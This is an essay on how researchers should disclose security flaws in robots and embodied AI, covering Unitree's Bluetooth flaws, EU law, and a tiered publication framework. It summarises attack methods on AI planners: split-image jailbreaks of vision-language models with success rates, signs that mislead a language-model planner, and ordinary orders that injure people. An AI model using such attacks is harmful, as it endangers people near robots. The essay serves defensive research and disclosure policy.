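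The payments don't follow the official severity scores. INCIBE lists the network flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7, yet Unitree paid four times as much for the Bluetooth flaw. That flaw scored lower partly because VulnCheck rates the attack as complex to carry out. VulnCheck's rating also leaves out the scoring system's optional measure of danger to people. A robot manufacturer that sets its bounties by the standard score could therefore pay more for a flaw that exposes a log file than for one that lets a stranger drive the machine into somebody.

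Money is unlikely to be the main reason anyone does this work. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, and the bounty was a quarter of the price of one robot. DJI paid more for the vacuum flaw, $30,000. Even a modest bounty may help a little, because it rewards a researcher for reporting privately and suggests that the company would rather have the report than threaten the person who sent it.

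Bounties can also work against the public, because a manufacturer can make payment conditional on its approval of anything the researcher publishes, and then withhold that approval. Unitree's payment evidently did not stop Laflamme, who published everything three weeks later. Researchers should still read the terms before sending a report, and turn down any bounty that would let the manufacturer delay publication indefinitely.

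### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made parts of this procedure compulsory for manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, adopted in October 2024, applies to "products with digital elements" that connect to a device or network. It has no special category for robots, but the definition includes connected vacuums, humanoids and warehouse arms. It also includes the manufacturer's own cloud service if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions, so Unitree's key service and SharkNinja's servers would probably qualify.

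The Act exempts medical devices (including most surgical robots), type-approved road vehicles and certified aircraft, because other EU laws cover their safety. It also exempts products developed exclusively for defence or national security. A robot such as the Vision 60 would probably not qualify for that exemption, because security teams use it as well as armed forces.

The first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers robots already on the market.

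"Actively exploiting" applies here only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. An experiment on the researcher's own robot doesn't count, so UniBLEed would not have triggered a report even if Laflamme had published it a month later. Based on the public evidence, the Shark flaw would not have triggered one either.

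The wider duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to run a coordinated disclosure policy, give a contact address for reports, repair flaws without delay, and provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the products it affects. In justified cases, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. These duties do not apply to units that reach the market before that date unless somebody substantially modifies them later. The manufacturer of a humanoid bought in 2026 may therefore have to report attacks on it but have no duty under the Act to repair it.

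The Act imposes almost no obligations on researchers. They may report a flaw to a national team or to ENISA, but they don't have to. The Act sets no embargo and no limit on the detail they publish, and it gives them no general protection from prosecution under national hacking laws. Even a manufacturer that complies fully with the Act can first learn of flaws in its robot when a researcher publishes them.

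### When there is no single manufacturer, or no patch

Critics object that coordinated disclosure assumes one responsible manufacturer and a flaw it can patch. Suppose a sign planted by an attacker makes the Porter, the invented hospital robot, drive into a ward it should avoid. The Porter's manufacturer rents the language model that plans the route and can't retrain it. The AI company that trained the model has never seen the hospital. Each has some reason to say the other should act, and there may be no fix when the embargo ends. Meanwhile, hospitals haven't been told about the flaw, though they could have covered the camera or kept the Porter out of certain corridors.

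In the earlier Go2 case, Laflamme expects one of the two flaws to stay open in the EDU edition because of that edition's purpose. Unitree presumably doesn't want to remove access that customers need to program the robot. So a manufacturer may have a legitimate reason not to ship a patch even when one is technically possible, and waiting longer to publish won't change that.

Defenders reply that the software industry has handled shared responsibility for decades, through coordinators such as CERT/CC. They also argue that a remedy need not remove the flaw. Under ISO/IEC 29147, a remedy can merely mitigate a vulnerability, and a robot manufacturer has more mitigations available than a chatbot company. The Porter's manufacturer can cap the robot's speed near people or keep it out of forbidden wards with ordinary software that the language model can't override. These changes take time to build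 and test, so a private warning is useful even if nobody retrains the model. And because the embargo has a deadline, it delays notice to hospitals by a few weeks or months at most.

The reply is convincing about shared responsibility. Coordinating a robot's four suppliers is difficult, but coordinating the Spectre disclosure was difficult too. The reply is less convincing about model-level flaws, because the words that fool a planner may work just as well after the deadline, both on the Porter and on any other robot with a similar model. Private notice is still worth giving for these flaws, but the embargo should be short unless the manufacturer is building a specific safeguard. The end of the embargo is not a new reason to publish the words themselves.

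## The case for full publication

Supporters of full publication argue that some manufacturers will fix a flaw only when it becomes public and reduces their sales. Such a company can answer a private report politely, question how serious the flaw is and put off the repair for years, while its customers know nothing about it. Supporters would also release a working exploit, because a program that anyone can run on the company's robot is harder to dispute than a written description.

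Supporters of full publication also believe that owners have a right to know what their robots are doing. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data from its sensors and internal services to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. They argue that this violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Because this was Unitree's own conduct and involved no attacker, a researcher who waited for the company's agreement before publishing would have let it decide whether customers could learn about the transmissions.

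Unitree gives a different account. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company stated on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and, once an owner connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. Outsiders can settle this disagreement only by repeating the measurement, and for that they need to know how Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly decoded Unitree's proprietary encryption. Researchers likewise need the details of an attack to reproduce and check it, and engineers need the attack to test their defences.

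Some owners may need the exploit too. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners in IEEE Spectrum to keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." If an owner can switch off a faulty service only by breaking into the robot, they need the exploit to fix it. Few hospitals would use it that way, but a university robotics laboratory might.

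### UniPwn

The best test of this view in robotics is UniPwn, an attack on Unitree robots that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published in September 2025, with contributions from Konstantin Severov. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The robots' wireless setup used the same secret keys on every unit, and the software didn't properly check what a phone sent it. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's computer.

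Makris and Finisterre already had a poor relationship with Unitree. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes their earlier finding about the Go1, an older robot dog. Anyone who found a public web interface could see where these robots were and, if one was online, watch its camera without logging in. The two men confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. Apparently in response to the same case, Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the keys to an outside cloud service and pointed out that it had discontinued the Go1 two years earlier, according to Pandaily.

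Sources disagree about when the pair first contacted Unitree about UniPwn. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* gives both April and 14 May 2025. The May date is much better supported. It is the first entry in the timeline that Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) published with its advisory on CVE-2025-35027, which credits the three researchers, and IEEE Spectrum also gives May. The April date may come from the flaw's official record. GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025) lists 15 April as the day AHA! reserved the CVE number, but organisations often reserve these numbers in batches before they have flaws to assign them to.

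The researchers tried to reach Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses. BeyondMachines reports that Unitree discussed a possible bounty but took two weeks to set up an address for security reports. According to the AHA! advisory, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. By then the two sides were also disputing whether Unitree was using encryption to hide code it had borrowed from MIT, which may have made the company less willing to talk. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped responding in July, while BeyondMachines reports that all contact ended in September, after the company announced a target valuation of $7 billion for its stock market listing.

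PC Gamer quotes the researchers as saying that Unitree had shown "no meaningful engagement". The complaint is fair, because Unitree estimated that a repair would take years, which was useless to anybody who owned one of the robots. But the company was not silent for the whole period, since it did reply and talk about money.

Makris and Finisterre also tried to privately warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 for work that included armed sieges and hostage negotiations. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers would have disclosed the flaw to the force before going public, but that the police ignored them.

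The researchers published their findings on 20 September, 129 days after first contacting Unitree, rather than the usual 90. Makris had already made some of the operational detail public by posting the shared keys on X in July. The September release added a full technical description, which Hackaday called comprehensive, and a proof of concept that restarted a robot. Restarting is a fairly mild demonstration, although a humanoid that restarts while walking may fall on someone. The description also explained how an attacker could run other commands, so choosing a mild demonstration did little to limit what readers could do.

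The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range without human involvement, though they did not report an outbreak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA agreed in its 30 September assessment, which GCVE reproduces, that an attacker could gain total control, but it classed the attack as not automatable.

By 25 September the release had attracted attention in the US Congress. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, whereas ten weeks earlier it had been talking about a timescale of years. However, the AHA! advisory recorded on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw. An undated entry in a vulnerability database, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519 · Unitree · Unitree B2+3*, lists no fixed version and advises owners to disable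 Bluetooth for now.

Supporters of full publication can fairly claim that the release changed what Unitree said, and perhaps also how it treated researchers, since the company later cooperated well with Laflamme over UniBLEed. The evidence that the release got robots repaired is much weaker.

Makris's next Unitree flaw became public on 26 February 2026 without any notice to the company. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) attributes the decision to "past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". That reason was out of date, because Unitree had by then been running its disclosure programme for three months and had just sent out the update for Laflamme's Go2 flaws. Makris had first approached AHA! on 30 December, so somebody could have emailed Unitree during the next eight weeks without delaying publication.

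### Mayoral-Vilches on manufacturers and "responsible disclosure"

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Klagenfurt, offers some evidence that other robot manufacturers have also been slow, though Unitree may still be unusually difficult. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and a grant to the company paid for part of the research. He therefore has a commercial interest in showing that manufacturers neglect security, although this doesn't make his figures wrong.

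The figures come from the Robot Vulnerability Database, which Alias set up, and cover three manufacturers. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry goods, Universal Robots makes arms that work beside people, and ABB makes a wide range of industrial robots. For each publicly recorded flaw, Mayoral-Vilches counted the days until the manufacturer mitigated it. MiR and Universal Robots had done nothing about some flaws that were more than a year old. ABB mitigated one flaw in 14 days, but took about 1,500 days on average, or more than four years.

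He then added flaws from private sources. About four in five of the known ABB flaws were public, compared with about one in five of those affecting MiR and Universal Robots. He treats a high public share as a sign that a manufacturer takes security seriously. It may be, but a low share can also result from researchers not publishing the flaws they find, and Alias was one of the groups finding flaws in these robots.

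The figures also may not describe how the three companies behave now, because they first appeared in an earlier paper. A few very old flaws could account for much of ABB's average, so a typical repair may have been quicker.

The data also count against the argument that publicity makes manufacturers act. The flaws that MiR and Universal Robots had left alone for over a year were already in a public database. Alias had also publicised batches of flaws in the two companies' robots in 2020, as "UR Bugs Week" and "MiR Bugs Week". Publicity may be needed to make some manufacturers act, but it evidently wasn't enough here.

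Mayoral-Vilches's broader complaint is that many of the field's "responsible disclosure" policies protect vendors more than users. They call for researchers to hand over months of work without pay or credit, set no deadline for the vendor to act, and discourage researchers from later publishing details that others could learn from. He writes that some vendors respond with legal threats, but he names no specific case.

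His main example is the disclosure policy that Open Robotics, the organisation then responsible for ROS 2, introduced in 2020. It had no deadline and did not provide for CVE numbers. Several research groups, including Alias, bypassed it and reported flaws directly to national computer emergency teams. Alias had a stake in this dispute too, because Open Robotics had not adopted suggestions based on Alias's earlier policy.

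His own proposal is less radical than full publication. Alias gives manufacturers 90 days, and he defends releasing technical details for teaching only after a flaw has been mitigated. He supports coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline, but thinks manufacturers have turned the practice into a way of buying silence. On education he comes closer to full publication. He wrote the *Robot Hacking Manual*, a set of case studies and step-by-step tutorials, because he believes robotics has too few people who know how to defend a robot and too little material to train them with.

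### The Volkswagen immobiliser paper

The best-known example of a manufacturer stopping a security paper involves car immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting until the car has verified a chip in the key. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, found that one widely used chip, Megamos Crypto, relied on weak cryptography. A thief could recover the secret stored in a key and start the car without that key. The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2013.

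Volkswagen, which used the chip in many of its cars, asked the High Court in London to intervene. It would have accepted a version of the paper without the chip's secret algorithm. The researchers refused, because other experts could not have checked their analysis without it. In June 2013 the judge granted an interim injunction that barred them from publishing the algorithm.

The case depended largely on how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. They had extracted it from key-programming software that a third party sold online, and the judge thought they had shown too little concern about whether the seller had obtained it honestly. He also gave more weight to the risk of car theft than to academic freedom. The injunction was temporary, pending a full trial, but the dispute delayed the paper by two years. After the two sides reached an agreement, the researchers published the paper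 in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

Supporters of full publication see this case as proof of what happens when researchers give notice. The software containing the algorithm had been on sale since 2009, so thieves could study it while car owners didn't know they might want a steering lock. The chip was also hardware, and two years of secrecy did not replace the keys that owners already had.

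That is a good argument against the injunction, but the researchers share some responsibility for the length of the delay. They could have accepted the shorter version in 2013, warned drivers and kept fighting to publish the algorithm. Both sides eventually agreed to a small cut, which suggests they might have done so earlier, although Volkswagen may have been more willing to compromise after two years.

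### Legal protection in 2026

Researchers in the United States have more legal protection than they did in 2013, though most of it covers testing rather than publication. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to make that class of device safer. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a manufacturer from suing.

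A second American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, restricts breaking the digital locks on software. It has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, which the Library of Congress renewed in October 2024 for three years. A researcher who buys a humanoid and decrypts its firmware can usually rely on this exemption. In the same decision, the Library refused to add a separate exemption for testing generative AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. Legal protection may therefore be less certain for research on the language model that plans a robot's movements than for research on its Bluetooth link, particularly if the model runs on another company's servers under terms that forbid such tests.

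American courts are reluctant to ban publication in advance, because the First Amendment protects speech. In August 2008 a federal judge stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in Boston's transit tickets at DEF CON. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

The European Union has no general protection for security researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each state to appoint a team that coordinates disclosure and accepts anonymous reports, but only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. A 2016 directive on trade secrets is more permissive. It generally allows people to learn a secret by taking apart a product they lawfully own, unless a valid contract forbids it. That would help a researcher who decoded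 a G1's encryption from the robot itself more than one who took an algorithm from somebody else's software.

Some countries have gone further. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who report a flaw promptly and do no more than necessary to prove it. They lose that protection if they publish without the consent of the national cybersecurity centre. A Belgian researcher who released something like UniPwn without that consent could not count on being protected. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who meet similar conditions, including promptly reporting the flaw to the system's owner and the national authority.

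Legal risk also gives researchers a reason to skip private notice, since a company that doesn't know about a paper can't ask a court to stop it. A better response is to report through a national team or another coordinator, anonymously if the manufacturer has a record of threats. Legal advice before the first email would also help, but an independent researcher with one second-hand robot may not be able to afford it, and even a weak lawsuit can end that person's project.

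### What a manufacturer's inaction justifies

When a manufacturer refuses to repair a dangerous robot, or offers to do so only in a few years, the researcher should warn the public. Owners of the affected Unitree robots needed to know which models were vulnerable, that an attacker nearby could take them over, and that they should disable Bluetooth or keep the robots away from people. A one-page warning can cover all of this without including an exploit.

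A manufacturer's failure to act doesn't mean the researcher should release working exploit code. Without a patch, the manufacturer's customers are the people most endangered by a public exploit, and they didn't cause the delay. Releasing the code pressures the company partly by putting those customers at risk, along with people who never bought the robot, such as passers-by and hospital patients.

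Supporters reply that people dismiss warnings that come without proof. Some evidence supports this. SharkNinja reportedly played down the vacuum flaw, and the Nottinghamshire police ignored an attempt to contact them. Most people in robotics have probably never seen an attack either. Mayoral-Vilches reports a 2019 survey of 52 ROS users in which only 9% had witnessed one. Supporters add that attackers may find the same flaw independently, in which case withholding the code protects nobody.

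But a researcher can prove that a flaw is real without giving every reader the means to use it. They can film the attack on their own robot, demonstrate it to a journalist, or give the code to a coordinator or another laboratory that will confirm the result publicly. Any of these would probably persuade a police force better than a code repository, which few officers could evaluate. tokay0 described the Shark attack but withheld his scripts, and SharkNinja fixed the flaw a week later. The comparison with UniPwn is loose, because a server is much easier to repair than a humanoid's firmware, but the Shark case shows that a company can act on a public account without ready-made code.

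The argument for publishing exploit code is more convincing once a manufacturer claims to have fixed the problem. Unitree announced in September 2025 that most of its fixes were complete, and owners needed somebody outside the company to check that claim. With a public exploit, any competent laboratory can test an update, even if the original researchers have moved on or signed a nondisclosure agreement. Sharing the code privately with a few laboratories would provide most of this benefit if they are willing to publish what they find.

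Makris and Finisterre were right to go public. They could reasonably have warned owners in July, as soon as Unitree spoke of a repair taking years. Instead, the shared keys came out in July and the full disclosure two months later, nearly the reverse of what owners needed. The case for including working code in September is weak. The flaws were simple enough that a skilled attacker could have written a program from a careful description, but other experts could have done the same to check the claim. Ready-made code was most useful to people without the skill to write it.

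Full publication makes more sense for a discontinued robot like the Go1, when the manufacturer doesn't intend to repair it. The fix in the CVE listing for the Go1 backdoor was for owners to disable the faulty service themselves, according to Axios. Many owners would need help with that. Researchers could release a tool that uses the flaw to get into the owner's robot, shuts the service down and does nothing else. This would still carry some risk, because an expert could take the tool apart and recover the attack, but owners would get a repair.

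## The case for publishing the pattern and withholding the operational detail

Software flaws are usually fixed by the time an embargo ends, but a model-level flaw may still be present in the robot. The author then has to decide how much detail to publish. Supporters of publishing only the pattern think this decision matters more than the publication date.

The argument depends on who can use each part of a finding. Many people can act on the pattern without repairing the model. An owner can restrict where the robot works, and another laboratory can look for the same weakness in a different model. Neither needs the exact wording that caused the failure. Operational detail mainly helps engineers who are testing a repair and attackers who want to repeat the result. If no repair is coming, the detail is just as useful to attackers, but fewer engineers need it, and the researcher can send it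 to them privately.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing software vulnerabilities often favours defenders, but that AI researchers had applied this conclusion to their own field, where they couldn't assume it held. Which side benefits more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway.

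Some robot flaws are hard to fix because the order that triggers them is harmless in other circumstances. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, which takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Failure-First's *Unified Theory of Embodied AI Failure*, from a small independent project that attacks AI systems to study how they fail, overstates the problem when it concludes that no safety training can remove this kind of flaw. It reasons that a model that learns to refuse the order when it is dangerous will also refuse it when it is safe, because the words are identical, but the robot also has cameras, and the two scenes look different. However, the Oxford Martin article reports that current models are poor at judging physical situations as they unfold, so a manufacturer can't yet count on the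 cameras.

Failure-First also claims that the most dangerous attacks are the hardest to detect. Its *State of Embodied AI Safety March 2026* (2026) ranks 13 kinds of attack by the physical harm they could cause and by how reliably the project's automated evaluators caught them. The evaluators tended to catch the more dangerous attacks less reliably (correlation −0.795). If that holds generally, the details of the worst attacks are the least useful to defenders. However, the danger rankings are the project's own judgments, and defenders can still protect people from attacks they can't detect, for example by limiting a robot's speed.

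### Failure-First's four factors

In a report on the dual-use obligations of researchers who attack embodied AI, Failure-First proposes assessing four factors before publication.

Severity is the worst physical harm someone could cause by repeating the attack. Property damage counts as low, a recoverable injury as medium, and a life-threatening injury as high. Researchers should rate severity for the most dangerous setting in which the robot might plausibly work. An order that is harmless while a robot handles foam blocks could kill someone if the same robot operated a hydraulic press.

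Reproducibility here means how easily an attacker could repeat the result. High reproducibility counts against releasing the details, although scientists normally want it. Reproducibility is lower if the attacker needs the model's weights or specialist knowledge of robotics, and higher if the same method works unchanged on other models and robots.

Defensibility is whether a known defence or mitigation exists, even if nobody has installed it yet. Failure-First argues that without one, publication gives attackers a capability and defenders only awareness.

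Publication helps defenders more than attackers when attackers already know the technique and defenders don't, but it helps attackers more when the technique is new to everyone.

Each family of attacks falls into one of three tiers, based on its ratings. Authors should publish only the pattern for tier 1, publish with defensive context for tier 2, and follow ordinary academic practice for tier 3. The table gives one family from each tier.

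| Tier | Attack family | Severity | Reproducibility | Defensibility | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long-horizon goal displacement | High | Medium | Very low | Favours attackers |
| 2 | Tool-chain hijacking | High | Medium | Low | Mixed |
| 3 | Trajectory alteration | Medium | Medium | Medium | Favours defenders |

In long-horizon goal displacement, a plan with many steps drifts towards a harmful result. The attack is harder to reproduce because an attacker has to understand how the particular model plans. Failure-First still puts it in tier 1 because no existing evaluator can judge the whole plan. Publishing the attack would give attackers a new technique and alert defenders to a problem for which they could not deploy a safeguard.

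Tool-chain hijacking exploits the other programs that a model calls while it works. Failure-First considers it just as severe, but software agents without bodies also use such programs, so publication would help the many people already working on defences. That benefit moves the family to tier 2.

Trajectory alteration changes the points a robot moves through. Software can already check whether a path stays within the robot's physical limits, and publication would help robot operators add that check. Failure-First therefore concludes that no special restrictions are needed.

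Failure-First, the project behind this proposal, published it itself, and the report describes its ratings as the author's judgement, not measurements. Adrian Wedd is the project's only human member. Failure-First states that AI agents running in sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code produce its reports, and that Wedd reviews the findings and takes responsibility for what it publishes.

The report also refers to 24 attack families but lists and rates only 13. The project's March 2026 summary mentions "13 evaluated families", so the other 11 may have been waiting for evaluation. Failure-First now counts 42 on its home page. Two of the 13 rated families have different defensibility ratings in different parts of the report. One is cross-embodiment transfer, in which an attack designed for one kind of robot works on another. Its defensibility is "low" in one table and "very low" in the next.

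There is no rule for combining the four ratings either. Long-horizon goal displacement and tool-chain hijacking differ by one step on defensibility and one on asymmetry, and a reader can't tell which of these changed the tier. In a later report, Failure-First tried to reduce the decision to a formula:

urgency of disclosure = C × P × (1 − D/5) ÷ (1 + O)

Each letter in the formula is a score from 0 to 5. C is the possible physical harm, P is how close vulnerable robots are to being used near people, D is how well defenders can act on the finding, and O is how much operational detail it contains. If a patch is available, D is 5 and the urgency is zero, so the finding goes into the lowest band, which is for internal records only. Owners might then never hear that they need the patch. Elsewhere in the same report, Failure-First states that urgency rises when a defence appears, the opposite of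 what the formula gives. The project calls the formula illustrative and has not validated it. The four factors are more useful as questions for an author to answer in writing.

### A decision about a kitchen robot

Suppose a team tests the Ladle, a fictional robot arm that sits on a kitchen counter and takes orders by voice or through a phone app. The Ladle refuses orders to hurt somebody, but it carries out ordinary kitchen orders without checking who is nearby. The team uses cold water, blunt tools and a dummy to test 60 everyday orders in settings where each would injure a person. The Ladle carries out 41 of them.

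Severity is high because the failure, which only wet a dummy in the laboratory, could fatally scald a small child in a real kitchen.

Reproducibility is very high because the attacker needs no technical skill. But anyone standing in the kitchen could pour the water themselves, so the main concern is an attacker who can give the robot orders from elsewhere, such as a former partner who still has access to the app. The danger is therefore narrower than the rating suggests, and the team can give owners practical advice.

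Defensibility is low. More training would probably reduce the 41 but not to zero, and this model of the Ladle has no sensor that reliably detects a hand. Owners can keep kettles and knives out of its reach and remove old users from the app. Failure-First rates defensibility against this family of attacks "very low" and states that no defence exists. That is hard to reconcile with its *Five Paradoxes of Embodied AI Safety*, which recommends force limits and monitoring of the space around a robot as measures available now.

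The asymmetry between attackers and defenders depends on which part of the finding the team means. Someone who wants to misuse the Ladle hardly needs to learn that it obeys orders, whereas a parent may assume that it would stop for a child. Publishing the pattern therefore helps defenders more. Publishing the list of 41 successful orders, with the arrangement of each scene, helps attackers more, because it saves them trial and error and gives a parent nothing useful beyond the warning. Failure-First rates the whole family "neutral", which hides this difference. Authors should rate the pattern and the operational detail separately.

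The team should send the complete list to the Ladle's manufacturer and to the company that trained its model. Failure-First suggests 90 days' notice, but 30 would be enough here, since owners can protect themselves as soon as they know and no repair is coming. The team should then publish the pattern, the result of 41 out of 60, an account of how it chose the orders and judged success, and advice for owners. It should leave the 60 orders and the scenes out of the paper.

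Now suppose the manufacturer develops a sensor that stops the arm whenever a person comes within reach, and fits it to almost every Ladle in use. A scald would be as serious as before and the orders just as easy to give, but defensibility would have risen from low to high. The team should then publish all 60 orders so that independent laboratories can check the sensor and other manufacturers can test their own arms. The sensor also changes the asymmetry, because details that mainly helped attackers would now help engineers too. The factors overlap, so an author should be careful not to count one fact twice.

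This decision assumes that the list is dangerous only to the Ladle. If a rival arm has the same flaw and no sensor, the team should withhold the list until that arm has a safeguard too.

### The split-image release

Researchers who attack chatbots already withhold some detail. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), for example, reports only aggregate results and omits the prompts that worked. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) explain more fully what they released and why. The paper studies vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It doesn't study robots, but it is relevant because some robots use such models as planners.

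Researchers found that models may refuse a harmful picture but accept it when it is split into several images. The models had learned to combine the pieces in their general training, but their safety training had covered only whole pictures.

This flaw is in the model itself, and the defences tested either made the model much less accurate on ordinary tasks or only partly worked. The most advanced attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Joining the images and screening the result before passing it to the model cut this to 6.4%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks involving several images fell from 79.7% to 33.1%, because many of those tasks depend on keeping the images apart. Additional safety training preserved most of the accuracy but only reduced the attack's success rate to 45.0%. That training used just 1,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so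 a larger effort might do better.

Rashid and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the flaw through official channels. They offered the full technical details and their proposed defence under an agreed embargo, and suggested publishing with the ACM CCS 2026 proceedings, about 90 days later. They were still waiting for replies when they revised the paper. They decided to publish because the flaw already existed in deployed systems and silence would delay work on defences. They are withholding the executable attack code regardless of how the companies respond.

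The paper contains the algorithms, mathematics and settings, which it describes as detailed enough for qualified researchers to rebuild the attack. Yet its ethics statement describes the same material as "intentionally kept non-operational". Preparing the most advanced attack against GPT-5.2 cost about $34 in queries and took roughly an hour of computing. Withholding the code will stop people who can't write it themselves, but probably not many others.

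The embargo was weak too, since the preprint was public while the researchers waited for the companies to answer. The paper mentions no notice to Meta or Alibaba, whose open models the researchers also attacked. The omission is significant because a robot manufacturer can build an open model into a product without contacting the company that trained it. Withholding the code was sensible, but the paper is closer to full publication than to publishing only the pattern.

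### When the pattern is the attack

The attack on the Ladle is just an ordinary order given at a dangerous moment, so anyone who has read only the pattern of the flaw can carry it out. Failure-First calls this a semantically benign attack and concedes that there is nothing to redact. Removing the dangerous part would mean not publishing the finding at all.

Failure-First argues for publishing it anyway, because any robotics engineer who thought about the problem for ten minutes would see the possibility. Silence would therefore keep defenders uninformed without hiding anything from attackers. Failure-First also applies its formula to a closely related finding, that the abilities which make a robot useful also make it dangerous. That finding scores 16, and anything above 8 calls for immediate publication. Publishing a flaw this obvious is clearly right. The author can still withhold the record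 of which orders worked in which scenes, though that is only a small precaution.

A flaw that isn't obvious is harder to handle. Rashid and colleagues describe the split-image flaw as previously undocumented, yet a reader needs only one sentence about it to try the simplest version. That version succeeded 62.9% of the time on an undefended Llama 4 Scout, more often than the advanced attack. Rashid and colleagues developed the advanced attack because a filter that recognises and rejoins the pieces can stop the simple one. Withholding the code for the advanced attack does little to protect a system that has no such filter.

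Describing the pattern more vaguely wouldn't help much. A developer who reads that "safety training misses some arrangements of images" doesn't know which arrangements to add to the training. A description precise enough to be useful would also reveal the attack.

If a flaw of this kind could cause serious physical harm and nobody has a defence, leaving out details won't solve the problem. The author must instead decide whom to tell first and how long to wait. The author should tell the affected manufacturers and the largest operators privately, give them a fixed period to add physical limits such as a lower maximum force, and then publish the pattern. This is coordinated disclosure, with a safeguard instead of a patch. The argument for publishing only the pattern adds little in such cases.

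### The cost to replication and peer review

Other researchers can't easily check a finding without the inputs that produced it. Failure-First accepts that its approach reduces reproducibility, and the loss can be large. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study by one independent author, reports that 4 of 15 conversations with three commercial language models ended in a jailbreak. The author ran only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful request, so a different outcome in a single conversation would move the rate by almost seven percentage points. The author didn't publish the successful prompts or the descriptions of two of the five requests, so readers can't check the rate by repeating the conversations, or judge how harmful those two requests were.

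Failure-First's own results have the same weakness. Failure-First says on its website that its datasets are open source and that researchers can verify its findings. According to its *Security Policy*, however, the adversarial datasets and full evaluation records are in a private repository. Without those records, an outsider would struggle to check the reported correlation between danger and detectability, which supports much of the project's argument for withholding detail.

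Openness may also help defenders directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks on language models, and defends its openness on the grounds that most jailbreak code is already public, the information the attacks extract is available through search engines, and developers can make models more robust by training them on successful attacks. Leading AI companies received the material before its release.

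The point about search engines doesn't apply to robots, because a search engine can supply text that a chatbot refuses to write but can't perform a physical action such as pouring boiling water. Developers still need many examples of an attack for training, and a description of the pattern doesn't provide them, but developers can receive those examples privately.

Supporters of withholding can reasonably argue that it is compatible with peer review. An author can show the inputs to the reviewers in confidence, or ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment and publish its result. The paper can still include the number of trials, the definition of success, the failures and the code that scored the results. The Ladle team could also publish a harmless version of its test, in which the arm pours water into the wrong cup, so that other laboratories could check the method without receiving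 a list of ways to injure someone.

Replication after publication is harder to arrange. The usual proposal is to give vetted researchers the withheld material. *ADVERSA* invites researchers to request the full material and offers summaries of the two hidden requests to "verified AI safety researchers", but doesn't explain how anyone becomes verified. An author who controls access may be tempted to refuse a critic, and may lose the files or leave the field. Independent researchers such as tokay0, who found the Shark vacuum flaw, have no university to vouch for them and could easily fail vetting. A repository run by the field might handle requests more fairly. Until one exists, a paper should at least state who can have the material, who decides, and how soon they will answer.

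Private sharing also works only if the recipient acts on the material. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes how hard it is for outside users to report model flaws to AI developers, and how much harder it is to get those flaws addressed. Failure-First's security policy lists ten reports to model providers, including Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, with the first notices sent on 7 April 2026. There is no evidence yet that Failure-First's private sharing has made any model safer. The policy records no outcomes, but it was last updated on 16 May, well before the 90-day minimum had passed.

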